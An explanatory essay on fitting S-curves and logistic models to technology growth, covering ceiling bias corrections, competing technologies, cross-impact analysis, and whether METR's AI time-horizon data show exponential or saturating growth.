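Early fits tend to underestimate the ceiling, as Modis acknowledged, and Wagenvoort measured by how much. Wagenvoort simulated 10,000 series of 50 annual observations for each of many stages of a logistic curve, then fitted them with the Fisher-Pry transform, choosing the ceiling that brought the transformed data closest to a straight line. At 5% of the true ceiling, the median estimate was 40% of the correct value, and half of all estimates lay between 20% and 55%. The fits also put the inflection point seven years away when it was ten years away. The bias lasted until the data covered 30% to 40% of the curve.

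Fitting the same data on an ordinary scale gave a median estimate of 70% of the true ceiling, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from a fifth of the true ceiling to 20 times it. The median forecast was too low, and the average forecast was far too high because a few enormous ceiling estimates raised it.

Checks in Wagenvoort's thesis suggest that the low bias depends on the type and amount of noise, although Wagenvoort calls it a fundamental property of fitting incomplete S-curves. With errors of about 10%, proportional to the level, even early estimates were roughly unbiased, and Wagenvoort had to raise the noise to 25% to demonstrate the bias. With very noisy, short series, the median estimate was too high.

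Modis deals with the low bias by fitting the same data several times with different weights and keeping the highest ceiling, which usually comes from the fit that gives most weight to recent data. This moves the estimate in the right direction if it is too low, but nothing in the method determines how far to move it. Wagenvoort's correction, a parametric bootstrap, uses simulations to estimate the size of the bias:

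1. Fit a logistic curve to the real data, and record the ceiling, growth rate, inflection date and amount of noise.
2. Simulate many series with the same growth rate and noise but a ceiling chosen in advance, and cut them off at different stages of growth.
3. Fit each simulated series in the same way. For each stage, calculate the average ratio of the fitted ceiling to the true one.
4. Find the stage that matches the real data, by comparing the time between the last observation and the fitted inflection date.
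5. Divide the original ceiling by the ratio for that stage, then estimate the other parameters again with the new ceiling fixed.

For example, if the first fit gives a ceiling of 400 and fits to the matching simulations give 40% of the true ceiling on average, the corrected ceiling is 1,000. The method works only if early data give good estimates of the growth rate and the noise, as they did in the main simulations. The bias must also be the same fraction of the ceiling whether the ceiling is high or low. This is true when the noise is constant on the Fisher-Pry scale, but not when errors have a fixed absolute size.

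Under these conditions, the correction raised the median estimate made at 5% of the ceiling from 40% of the true value to about 100%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 60% to 125%. When Wagenvoort doubled the noise, the median for data covering 1% to 5% of the curve was still only 30% to 80% of the true ceiling.

Wagenvoort then applied the correction to real data. The corrected curve for solar power rises from 1,852 gigawatts of capacity in 2024 to 9,035 in 2030. The curves for electric vehicles rise from about 20% to about 70% of new car sales, and from about 5% to more than 25% of cars on the road. These series have several times as much noise as the main simulations, and the electric vehicle data cover only 15 years. Wagenvoort presents the results as illustrations of the method.

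The 2030 forecasts for solar power and car sales are also a weak test of the corrected ceilings. The solar forecast implies growth of 30% a year, which is roughly how fast solar power was already growing, so a log-linear trend would give almost the same figure for 2030. For car sales, the forecaster can assume a ceiling of 100% and skip the bootstrap. According to Wagenvoort, the electric share has been doubling about every two years. At a share of 20% the odds are 1 to 4, and if they double every two years they reach 2 to 1 by 2030, a share of 67%.

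### Taking the ceiling from outside the data

As the car example shows, a ceiling taken from market size or a physical limit can replace the most uncertain part of the fit. But a limit that is certain is often too high to be useful, and a tighter estimate brings in new assumptions. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of an epidemic, which can't infect more people than the population, $P$. A simple model gives a lower ceiling of $P(1-1/R_0)$, where $R_0$ is the number of people each infected person infects at the start. The ceiling is half the population if $R_0$ is 2 and two thirds if it is 3. But $R_0$ is hard to measure early in an outbreak, and the formula assumes that everyone mixes at random. Similarly, electric vehicles can't exceed 100% of car sales, but some buyers may never switch.

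Some epidemic forecasters consider predictions reliable once cases pass a third of the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues would trust this rule only when the ceiling is estimated from independent evidence. If the estimate comes from the same fit as the predictions and is far too low, the forecaster will believe that cases have already passed a third of the ceiling.

When no such limit is available, a forecaster can use the history of other technologies. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the set of probabilities assigned to a parameter's possible values before the data are used to update them. Wagenvoort based priors for growth rates and noise on the 120 mature technologies and applied them to solar and wind power. The resulting estimates put wind at between 12% and 63% of its eventual ceiling (90% interval), and solar at between 0.3% and 14%. Solar could therefore level off anywhere from 7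 to more than 300 times its current level. The forecast for 2050 ranges from 13 to 470 petawatt-hours a year, compared with 31 for all the electricity the world generated in 2024. The difference between wind and solar is expected from the identification problem, since wind's growth has started to slow and solar's is still nearly exponential.

A prior has the most influence where the data are least informative, so the forecast depends on whether the new case resembles the old ones. Wagenvoort's priors come only from technologies that had already levelled off. A prior can also make a poor forecast look precise. In *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information*, Lee, Lei and Mallick (2020) fitted Richards curves to many countries at once, so that data from other countries informed each country's estimate. They forecast a final total of 1,760,569 cases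 in the United States, which went on to record many times that number. They had warned that forecasts from early epidemic data are often misleading. Pooling countries could not help much when most of them were at an early stage too.

A forecaster can also leave the ceiling open and report the outcome for several possible values. Wagenvoort does this for the International Energy Agency's net-zero scenario, in which solar capacity reaches 24.2 terawatts by 2050. If solar's ceiling is below about 25 terawatts, the world is unlikely to meet the scenario's targets, and if it is higher, solar should reach them early. Readers can then judge the ceiling themselves, using evidence about land, grids or materials that is missing from the growth data. But the range may be too wide to plan around, and someone still has to choose its highest and lowest values.

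Some forecasters conclude from this that an exponential is the better default until someone identifies a specific limit. Others reply that an exponential will eventually be wrong and prefer to publish several curves. The choice depends on how far ahead the forecast goes. If growth is logistic, an exponential with the right growth rate overshoots by less than 10% while the true level is below 9% of the ceiling. If damping starts earlier than in a logistic, the error passes 10% sooner. To check that a forecast stays within the safe range, a forecaster needs only a minimum value for the ceiling, which is easier to defend than an exact one. Sandberg and colleagues suggest using a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as this minimum, but it is often only about twice the current level, which is too low to justify extending the exponential.

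## Technologies that replace, compete with or help each other

The ceiling of an S-curve is usually the limit of one technology. Propeller aircraft have a top speed, for example, but a forecast of how fast people will fly must also account for jets. The way the curves of several technologies combine depends on whether a new technology replaces the older one, takes part of its market or increases demand for it.

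### Successive generations

The simplest way to combine S-curves is to add them, as in the analysis of US nuclear tests. Meyer (1994), in *Bi-logistic growth*, presented a model for systems with two phases of logistic growth, which can overlap or follow each other:

$$y = \frac{K_1}{1+e^{-r_1(t-t_1)}}+\frac{K_2}{1+e^{-r_2(t-t_2)}}$$

Each phase has its own ceiling, growth rate and midpoint, and the total levels off at $K_1+K_2$.

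In *Human Population Dynamics Revisited with the Logistic Model*, Marchetti, Meyer and Ausubel (1996) used logistic curves to model how technology affects the number of people a country can support. For England, they fitted one curve that levels off at 5 million people under medieval technology and another that adds 48 million with industrialisation. For Japan, they fitted a curve that adds 103 million people to a pre-industrial level of 33 million, with its midpoint in 1950.

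Later censuses provide an out-of-sample test. The fitted curves for Japan give about 129 million people in 2010, and the census counted 128 million. This was a fairly easy forecast, since Japan already had 124 million people in 1992. By 2024 the curves had risen to 132 million, while the population had fallen to about 124 million. The curves could not have predicted this decline, because a sum of rising curves cannot fall. England had 56.5 million people in 2021, above its fitted ceiling of 53 million.

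A sum treats the phases as independent. Meyer and Ausubel (1999), in *Carrying capacity*, instead kept a single growing quantity and let its ceiling rise along an S-curve as people invent and adopt technologies that lift the limit:

$$\frac{dy}{dt}=r\,y\left(1-\frac{y}{K(t)}\right),\qquad K(t)=K_1+\frac{K_2}{1+e^{-s(t-t_K)}}$$

If $r$ is 0.5 a year and the quantity stands at 95 under a ceiling of 100, it grows by 2.4 a year. If a new technology suddenly raises the ceiling to 400, growth jumps to 36 a year, although $r$ has not changed. The forecaster has to estimate the date and size of such a jump from evidence about the technology.

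Forecasters who don't know what the next technology will be sometimes use an envelope curve, a smooth line that touches the S-curves of successive technologies. The physicist Robert Ayres promoted the method in the 1960s. If each generation has ten times the ceiling of the previous one and arrives 20 years later, each generation levels off but the envelope grows exponentially at 12% a year. Extending the envelope assumes that a successor will arrive on schedule.

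An envelope has few independent data points, because each generation contributes roughly one. Marchetti and colleagues fitted four growth pulses to the population of the United States and drew a "superlogistic" curve through the pulses' midpoints. The curve levels off at about 390 million around 2100. A logistic curve has three parameters, so four midpoints leave almost no data to test the fit. Marchetti and colleagues called the exercise "acrobatic" and acknowledged that other sets of pulses fitted equally well.

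Adding S-curves is also wrong for parts of one product. *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part I* explains that a disk drive's performance depends on how improved components interact with new ways of putting them together. If each part multiplies the performance of the whole, the forecaster should multiply the parts' S-curves, as one model of AI progress does.

### The airspeed record

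*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes the airspeed record as a series of three or four generations of technology, each improving until it reached its limits and was replaced by a better one. Some of the official records fit this pattern.

| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston engine and propeller | 755 |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Turbojet | 976 |
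| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Turbojet with afterburner | 1,822 |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Turbojet working partly as a ramjet | 3,332 |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Same type as the YF-12A | 3,530 |

From 1939 to 1976, the air speed record doubled about every 17 years. Extended to 2026, that trend reaches 28,000 km/h, roughly the speed of a satellite in low orbit. The actual record has stayed at 3,530 km/h since 1976.

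The essay gives two reasons why the succession stopped. Ramjets, which use the aircraft's own speed to compress incoming air, reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h, and there was no economic or regulatory will to develop anything better. The second seems more important, because a faster technology already existed. The rocket-powered X-15 reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, but it didn't qualify for the record because a bomber carried it into the air. Demand for faster jets was weak. Satellites had taken over much of the reconnaissance work, missiles had replaced many fast bombers, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land. A forecaster extending an envelope curve therefore needs to know whether engineers could build the next generation and whether anyone will pay for it.

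### Two technologies in one market

Envelope curves and sums leave out the effect of a new technology on the one already in use. Forecasters can include it with the Lotka-Volterra equations, which Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s to study populations of predators and prey. In the version for technologies, each one has a logistic equation with an extra term for the other:

$$\frac{dy_1}{dt}=r_1y_1\left(1-\frac{y_1-s_{12}\,y_2}{K_1}\right),\qquad \frac{dy_2}{dt}=r_2y_2\left(1-\frac{y_2-s_{21}\,y_1}{K_2}\right)$$

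Here $s_{12}$ is the effect of technology 2 on technology 1, and $s_{21}$ is the reverse. Technology 1 stops growing when it reaches its effective ceiling, $K_1+s_{12}y_2$. Technology 2 lowers this ceiling if $s_{12}$ is negative and raises it if $s_{12}$ is positive.

Pistorius and Utterback (1997), in *Multi-mode interaction among technologies*, classified relations between technologies by the signs of their effects on each other. If both effects are negative, the technologies compete. If both are positive, they help each other, which ecologists call symbiosis. If the signs differ, one technology gains at the other's expense, like a predator. Escobido (2009), in *A Dynamic Model of Competition*, worked out where each relation leads. The table gives the final levels in Escobido's example of two otherwise identical technologies, as percentages of what each would reach alone.

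| Relation | $s_{12}$ | $s_{21}$ | Technology 1 | Technology 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | −0.5 | −0.5 | 67% | 67% |
| Predator-prey | +0.5 | −0.5 | 120% | 40% |
| Mutual help | +0.5 | +0.5 | 200% | 200% |

These outcomes do not depend on which technology starts ahead, but when competition is stronger, the starting levels can decide which one survives. When Escobido set both effects to −1.5, only one technology survived, and a starting level of 0.11 instead of 0.10 was enough for a technology to survive. If two technologies help each other so strongly that the product of their positive effects reaches 1, both grow without limit in the equations, which is unrealistic.

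A rival product can lower a ceiling that looked well established. Suppose an old product starts at 1 sale a year and has a ceiling of 100, with a growth rate $r$ of 0.5 a year. A new product has the same ceiling and growth rate but reaches its midpoint in year 20. Each sale of the new product lowers the old product's ceiling by half a sale, so $s_{12}$ is −0.5. Escobido notes that established technologies threaten new ones less than other newcomers do. For simplicity, this example sets the old product's effect on the new one to zero.

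| Year | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New product | 0.1 | 0.7 | 7.6 | 50.0 | 92.4 | 99.3 |
| Old product's effective ceiling | 100.0 | 99.7 | 96.2 | 75.0 | 53.8 | 50.3 |
| Old product | 11.0 | 59.8 | 92.9 | 84.9 | 63.7 | 54.1 |
| Old product without the rival | 11.0 | 60.0 | 94.8 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

In year 10, a forecaster with perfect sales data for the old product would estimate its ceiling at about 100. But sales peak at 94 in year 16 and then fall towards 50.

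The relationship between two technologies can also change. Utterback, Pistorius and Yilmaz (2018), in *The Dynamics of Competition and of the Diffusion of Innovations*, give the example of ice. In the nineteenth century, people cut ice from ponds in winter and stored it for summer. Steam-powered freezing then made ice available all year, which encouraged people to use refrigeration and tripled the demand for pond ice. Both kinds of ice later lost most of their market to the electric refrigerator.

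Utterback and colleagues also estimated how the signs changed over time for plywood and oriented strand board, a cheaper panel made from smaller trees. They fitted the equations to sales from 1964 to 2014, one decade at a time. At first the products helped each other, then strand board grew at plywood's expense, and after 1999 they competed. However, builders used both products, so a construction boom would have raised sales of both and could have looked like mutual help. The fitted relation tended to switch from mutual help to predator-prey when construction fell. Utterback and colleagues accept that other explanations are possible and do not present the model as a way to forecast.

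Montrey and Utterback had made an actual forecast for these panels in 1990, using a simpler method that assumed the panels would grow at least as fast as plywood had in its early decades. The forecast seemed optimistic at the time but turned out to be too low.

### Cross-impact and trend impact analysis

The Lotka-Volterra equations need past data on both technologies. A ban or a scientific breakthrough may have no past data, so forecasters ask experts how likely it is. Experts who judge each event separately can overlook that one event makes another more or less likely. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised cross-impact analysis in 1966 to account for these links, and Gordon and Hayward (1968) described a computer version in *Initial Experiments with the Cross Impact Matrix Method of Forecasting*. The procedure is as follows:

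1. List the events that could matter before a chosen date.
2. Ask experts for the probability of each event.
3. For each pair, ask how much one event would change the probability of the other.
4. Pick an event at random and draw a random number to decide whether it happens. Then adjust the probabilities of the events still undecided.
5. Continue until every event is decided, and repeat the whole simulation many times to see how often each combination occurs.

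Forecasters can then change one probability, for instance to represent a new policy, and run the simulation again.

Gordon and Hayward adjusted an event's probability $P$ with the formula

$$P' = P + S\left(1-\frac{t_m}{t}\right)P(1-P)$$

where $S$ is the strength of the link, from −1 to 1, $t$ is the length of the forecast period and $t_m$ is the time at which the other event happens. A late event has less effect because little time remains. The formula keeps probabilities between 0 and 1, but even the strongest link can raise a probability of 30% only to 51%. Asking experts directly for conditional probabilities avoids this restriction.

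Suppose experts give a 40% chance that battery costs will halve by 2035 and a 30% chance that a country will ban new diesel lorries by then. They also think the ban is 60% likely if battery costs halve. The chance of both events is therefore 40% of 60%, or 24%. Subtracting this from the 30% chance of a ban leaves a 6% chance that the ban happens and costs do not halve. Dividing 6% by the 60% chance that costs do not halve gives a 10% chance of a ban in that case.

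The simulation also has to lower the chance of a ban when battery costs don't halve. If it raises the chance to 60% when they halve but leaves it at 30% when they don't, the ban will happen in 42% of the runs where it determines battery costs first, instead of 30%.

Experts can also give incoherent probabilities, meaning numbers that cannot all be true. If they had put the chance of a ban at 90% when battery costs halve, the chance of both events would be 36%, which is more than the 30% they gave for a ban under any circumstances. With their other two answers, the highest possible figure is 75%. Practitioners have several ways to repair such answers:

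- They can show the experts the limit and ask them to reconsider.
- They can ask only for numbers that cannot conflict, such as the chance that costs halve and the chance of a ban in each case. With answers of 40%, 90% and 5%, the overall chance of a ban is 39%.
- They can use a computer to find the coherent probabilities closest to the experts' answers, as Duperrin and Godet did in their SMIC method in the mid-1970s.

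Automatic repairs can introduce claims that nobody made. In this example, least squares changes the experts' 40%, 30% and 90% to 37%, 33% and 89%. The changes are small, but together they imply that a ban is impossible without cheap batteries. The experts should therefore see the repaired probabilities before anyone uses them.

Trend impact analysis, which Gordon and colleagues developed in the 1970s, estimates how possible future events would change a trend. The forecaster first extends past data to get a baseline without surprises. For each possible event, experts then estimate its probability over time, how soon the trend would respond, how large the effect would become and how much of it would last. A simulation randomly selects which events occur, using those probabilities, and adds their effects to the baseline.

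In the lorry example, suppose the baseline for 2035 is sales of 100,000 electric lorries. Cheap batteries would add 50,000 and a ban would add 100,000.

| Outcome | Sales in 2035 | Probability with the link | Probability if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither event | 100,000 | 54% | 42% |
| Cheap batteries only | 150,000 | 16% | 28% |
| Ban only | 200,000 | 6% | 18% |
| Both events | 250,000 | 24% | 12% |

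The average forecast is 150,000 in both cases, but the link doubles the chance of the highest outcome. A planner would need to know this when deciding how many charging stations to build.

### Measuring the links

All these methods need information that a single-series fit doesn't. A logistic curve has three parameters. The Lotka-Volterra equations have eight for two technologies, counting the starting levels, and 120 for ten. A cross-impact analysis of ten events needs 10 probabilities and 90 judgments about links. More data on one technology can't replace this information. In the two-product example, a forecaster could learn very little about $s_{12}$ even from perfect sales data for the first ten years, because the new product was still too small to have much effect. The forecaster needs data on both technologies from a period when they affected each other, or independent evidence about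 the links.

Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, took the links from patent citations. They used nearly 10 million US patents in about 650 fields and assumed that a field grows faster when the fields it cites are growing quickly. In the long run, their model gives

$$g_i = a_i+\beta\sum_j W_{ij}\,g_j$$

where $g_i$ is the growth rate of field $i$, $a_i$ is the contribution of its own research effort and $W_{ij}$ is the share of its citations that go to field $j$. Because the citations supply the weights, one number, $\beta$, describes the overall strength of more than 400,000 possible links between fields. The estimates of $\beta$ ranged from 0.85 for one-year growth to 0.94 for ten-year growth.

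In an example with $\beta = 0.5$, two fields draw equally on each other and on themselves. Research effort grows by 2% a year in the first field and 5% in the second, and their knowledge grows by 2.75% and 4.25% a year. If research effort in the first field grows by 4% instead, its knowledge growth rises to 4.25%. Knowledge growth in the second field also rises, to 4.75%, even though its research effort still grows by 5%.

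In the real data, a field's growth was clearly correlated with that of the fields it cited. When Pichler and colleagues shuffled the links at random, the correlation fell to about zero, so a general rise in patenting is unlikely to explain it. They then fitted the network model to data up to 2002 and forecast patent counts for 2003 to 2017. Its percentage error was on average about 20 points smaller than that of ARIMA models, standard time-series models that forecast each field from its own past. The improvement was 28 points when they gave the network model the linked fields' actual later growth, which a real forecaster would not have.

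This is good evidence that links between fields can improve a forecast, though the benefit was uneven. Without future data, the network model did better on average in 63% of fields and significantly worse in 18%. All the forecasts started from 2002, so the 15 years of results are not 15 independent tests. Patent counts measure inventive activity, and more patents need not mean faster or cheaper products. Pichler and colleagues kept the list of fields fixed, so their model cannot predict the arrival of an entirely new technology.

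## Whether AI capability follows an exponential or an S-curve

When Kwa and colleagues introduced METR's time horizons, they compared their exponential trend with several other curves, including a logistic one. The logistic curve's inflection point lay far in the future, so they saw no sign of a slowdown. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to newer data and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared. If they were right, growth in the time horizon had already begun to slow.

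### A logistic curve through 15 models

Ge and colleagues used 15 models that METR had labelled as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their curve is

$$h = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d+\delta_2)$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon, $d$ is the release date and $\gamma$ is the ceiling. They chose the three parameters that gave the smallest squared errors in $h$. They also fitted a more complex model, which multiplies a curve for a model's base ability by a curve for its reasoning. The table gives their mean squared errors, with the square root as a typical miss in minutes.

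| Curve | What the fit optimised | Mean squared error | Typical miss (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | Squared error in $h$ | 27.37 | 5 |
| Product of logistic curves | Likelihood of the task results | 203.69 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | Squared error in $\log h$ | 339.93 | 18 |
| Product of splines (flexible curves) | Likelihood of the task results | 511.80 | 23 |
| Product of exponentials | Likelihood of the task results | 2,874.67 | 54 |

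The single logistic curve has less than a tenth of the exponential's error. However, Ge and colleagues warn that the comparison is unfair, because they scored every curve on the data used to fit it, their own models have more parameters, and the fits optimised different things. The last row shows the effect of optimising different things. The product of exponentials reduces to METR's exponential when its reasoning term shrinks to nothing, so it could hardly have done worse if both fits had optimised the same thing, but its error is eight times as large. The ranking therefore reflects the fitting methods as well as the shapes of the curves.

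Squared error in minutes also gives most of the weight to the newest models. METR's original estimates were 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 and 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A 20% miss is about 1 minute for GPT-4 and 35 minutes for the newer model, so squaring makes the newer model's miss count about 1,000 times as much. The two misses count equally if the error is measured in logarithms.

For example, we can draw a logistic curve through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 56 minutes, with a midpoint on 6 June 2025 and a ceiling of 200 minutes. This curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 6 seconds, which is 50 times too low. The error adds less than 2 to the mean squared error over 15 models, so data from before 2024 can have almost no effect on a fit that minimizes mean squared error.

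A forecaster who cares only about the newest models might accept that. But a good reason to prefer errors in logarithms is that least squares works best when the measurements are about equally uncertain, and METR's are equally uncertain only on a logarithmic scale. The 95% intervals for both GPT-4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max extend roughly a factor of two either way.

Because the latest models carry so much weight, the inflection date depends on a handful of measurements. Absolute growth peaks at an inflection point, so if one had passed by late 2025, the horizon should have been gaining fewer minutes per day. It rose from 56 minutes in February to 138 minutes with GPT-5 in August, or half a minute a day. It then rose by a third of a minute a day until GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. This apparent slowdown could be measurement error, because the interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs from 81 to 411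 minutes. If the horizon had kept doubling every 165 days after GPT-5, it would have reached 214 minutes, well inside that interval.

METR gives a similar reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its series: small differences in the early data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

### Multiplying base ability by reasoning

Ge and colleagues also offer an explanation of why growth might slow. They suggest that base models improved exponentially as developers added data and parameters, then levelled off because further scaling cost too much. Training models to reason, which began with OpenAI's o1, then kept overall growth going. Their model is

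$$h = \gamma_1\,b(d)\,\big(1+\gamma_2\,r(d)\big)$$

where $b$ is base ability and $r$ is reasoning ability, each a logistic curve over release dates. For models that do not reason, the second bracket is 1. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. Ge and colleagues conclude that exponential growth will end unless another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives, and they leave it to experts in the field to judge whether one will.

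They support the model with a theorem about a simpler product of $k$ logistic curves, whose midpoints are evenly spaced at a distance $\alpha$ of at least 2:

$$f(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{k}\sigma(x-i\alpha)$$

Before time 0, $f$ grows exponentially, in proportion to $e^{kx}$. After the last midpoint it stays between a quarter and 1. In between, it is roughly

$$f(x)\approx \exp\!\left(-\frac{\alpha}{2}\Big(k-\frac{x}{\alpha}\Big)^2\right).$$

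Ge and colleagues describe this middle phase as continued exponential progress with a shrinking base. To see how quickly it shrinks, we can differentiate the logarithm of $f$, which gives the proportional growth rate:

$$\frac{d\ln f}{dx}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(1-\sigma(x-i\alpha)\big)$$

Each term starts near 1 and falls to 0 as its curve levels off. For three curves with midpoints at times 4, 8 and 12, the growth rate falls throughout.

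| Time | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional growth rate | 2.98 | 2.48 | 1.50 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Doubling time | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 1.34 | 38 |

This happens because a logistic curve's proportional growth rate is highest at the start, when its level is still negligible. The later technologies in the product are already growing at their full proportional rate at time 0, so that rate can't rise to compensate when the earlier ones level off. The same is true of any product of rising logistic curves, whatever their midpoints and speeds.

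Measured growth in METR's series sped up instead of slowing. On the original tasks, the doubling time was 196 days for the whole period, 165 days for models released since 2023 and 109 days for those released since 2024. Some of the difference could be chance, since the shorter periods contain fewer models. But if the acceleration is real, a plain product of logistic curves cannot explain it.

The model that Ge and colleagues fitted can explain the acceleration because its second bracket includes a 1. This makes reasoning start as a small bonus on top of base ability, so its contribution to proportional growth first rises and then falls. For example, if reasoning eventually multiplies the horizon by ten, this contribution peaks when reasoning is at 24% of its own ceiling. The fitted model allows a temporary acceleration, while the theorem describes a product whose proportional growth can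 only slow.

A temporary acceleration need not end in a plateau. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the same data, predicts that growth will return to a slower exponential in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of spending on compute. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and developers have used it to teach reasoning. A developer can raise reinforcement learning's share of compute from 1% to 50% only once. After that, the compute used for it can grow only as fast as total compute.

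### What later models scored

The logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, in early June 2025. METR's original estimates were 94 minutes for o3, released that April, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released that July, so the curve was at about 100 minutes in early June. Its ceiling is therefore roughly 200 minutes, or 3 hours 20 minutes.

METR had already published a higher estimate two months before the paper appeared, giving Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 289 minutes on the original tasks, although the interval started at 110 minutes and so included the ceiling. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, and even the lower end of its interval was 5.3 hours, as Cotra notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In May, METR estimated roughly 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't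 sure they trust it*.

METR measured the last two models with a revised set of tasks, on which GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer than before. Raising the single logistic curve's ceiling by the same 55% brings it to about 5 hours, which is still below the whole interval for Claude Opus 4.6 and less than a third of the estimate for Mythos Preview. The horizon did not level off at that ceiling.

The product model did better because it followed METR's exponential into the summer of 2026. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and doubling every 196 days gives an estimated forecast of about 6 hours for early July, or 10 hours after adding 55%. Mythos Preview had passed that by May. The plateau was due after July, and the evidence for that period is less detailed. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities were still growing exponentially in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. This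 is evidence against a plateau in the summer of 2026, at least for tasks a computer can check.

Ge and colleagues wrote that they wanted to expose how fragile exponential forecasts are. They did not present either model as a forecast to rely on, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. But their abstract makes the stronger claim that the data do not support exponential growth "even in shorter-term horizons". A later version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, is titled *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. It keeps the original aim and adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. The new measurements count against the claim in the title much more than against the claim that exponential forecasts are fragile.

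The new measurements don't prove that growth is exponential, since an S-curve that levels off at a time horizon of several months would fit everything measured so far. But they were above the exponential trend, whereas a coming plateau would have put them below it. In January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, used the past trend to forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

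### Four curves that fit equally well

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tested more directly how fragile the forecasts are. METR first estimates each AI model's horizon and then fits a trend to the estimates. Moss did both at once with a Bayesian model that, like Epoch AI's capability index, gives every AI model an ability and every task a difficulty. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human, plus a random amount for each task, because tasks of the same length are not equally hard.

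Ability in this model corresponds to the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line in ability is an exponential in hours. Moss tried four shapes for ability over time:

- a straight line, with two parameters
- a quadratic curve, which allows superexponential growth
- a power law, which can be faster or slower than exponential
- a saturating curve, which levels off.

All four fitted METR's data about equally well. When Moss compared how well they predicted results left out of the fit, their scores differed by at most about six points. Their forecasts were much further apart. The table gives the average date at which the 50% horizon reaches one month and 125 years, with 95% intervals. Moss chose 125 years because the AI Futures forecasters associate a horizon that long with an AI that can automate coding.

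| Ability over time | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

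The second threshold is 1,500 times the first, or 10.6 doublings. In Moss's linear model, the doubling time is 4.3 months, so going from the first threshold to the second takes almost four years. In the quadratic model, it takes 25 months because the doubling time keeps shrinking.

Each interval assumes its own curve is right, so none includes uncertainty about the shape. Moss concludes that the choice of curve depends mostly on the forecaster's prior beliefs. The good scores don't help much with that choice, because they measure how well each curve predicts other results from the same period. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and the data barely changed the prior estimate of that date.

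Moss fitted a power law that allowed growth to be either faster or slower than exponential, and the data did not support slower growth. This is some evidence against a slowdown, but the saturating curve could still fit because it can stay almost straight until the last measurement and bend afterwards.

A METR researcher replied that Moss had used only the models in the revised dataset, although METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019. The researcher expected a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law to fit the whole period best. Moss then refitted the curves to all the data, and the scores were even closer together, differing by at most three points. However, adding the older models introduced a kink that none of the smooth curves fit well. Ge and colleagues also see a change around the time of the kink, when reasoning models arrived.

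The replies had more effect on another of Moss's claims, that METR overstates its 80% horizons about tenfold. Moss distinguished a task of typical difficulty from a randomly chosen one. If a model succeeds 95% of the time on half of all one-hour tasks and 45% of the time on the other half, it would succeed about 80% of the time on a task midway between them in difficulty, but only 70% of the time on a randomly chosen one. Moss thought METR was calculating the horizon for tasks of typical difficulty.

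The METR researcher pointed out that METR fits its curve to all attempts at tasks of each length, so the hard tasks already lower it. For the newest model in the comparison, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss's figures were about 110 minutes for a typical task and 5 minutes for a random one. Moss accepted that the description of METR's method had been wrong, but doubted that the method matched either definition.

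A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss's were so short because of tasks that no human had been timed on. METR's staff estimate the length of those tasks, often inaccurately, and Moss's model treats the inaccuracy as variation in difficulty. Moss found this explanation plausible. The 80% horizons are therefore uncertain by a large factor in either direction, but this uncertainty mainly affects the level of the series. In Moss's linear model, the horizon reaches one month 20 months later for random tasks than for typical ones, but the trend stays straight.

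### How the measure shapes the curve

All these fits use the time horizon as the measure of progress. The same progress can have a different shape when measured another way. For example, if models' odds of success on a benchmark double every year, the odds grow exponentially while the success rate follows an S-curve.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of success | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
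| Success rate | 11% | 20% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% |
| Base-2 logarithm of the odds | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The odds of success grow exponentially, their logarithm rises in a straight line, and the success rate follows an S-curve. Someone who saw only the success rate might conclude that progress was slowing, because the yearly gain had fallen from 17 percentage points to 9, even though the odds were still doubling every year.

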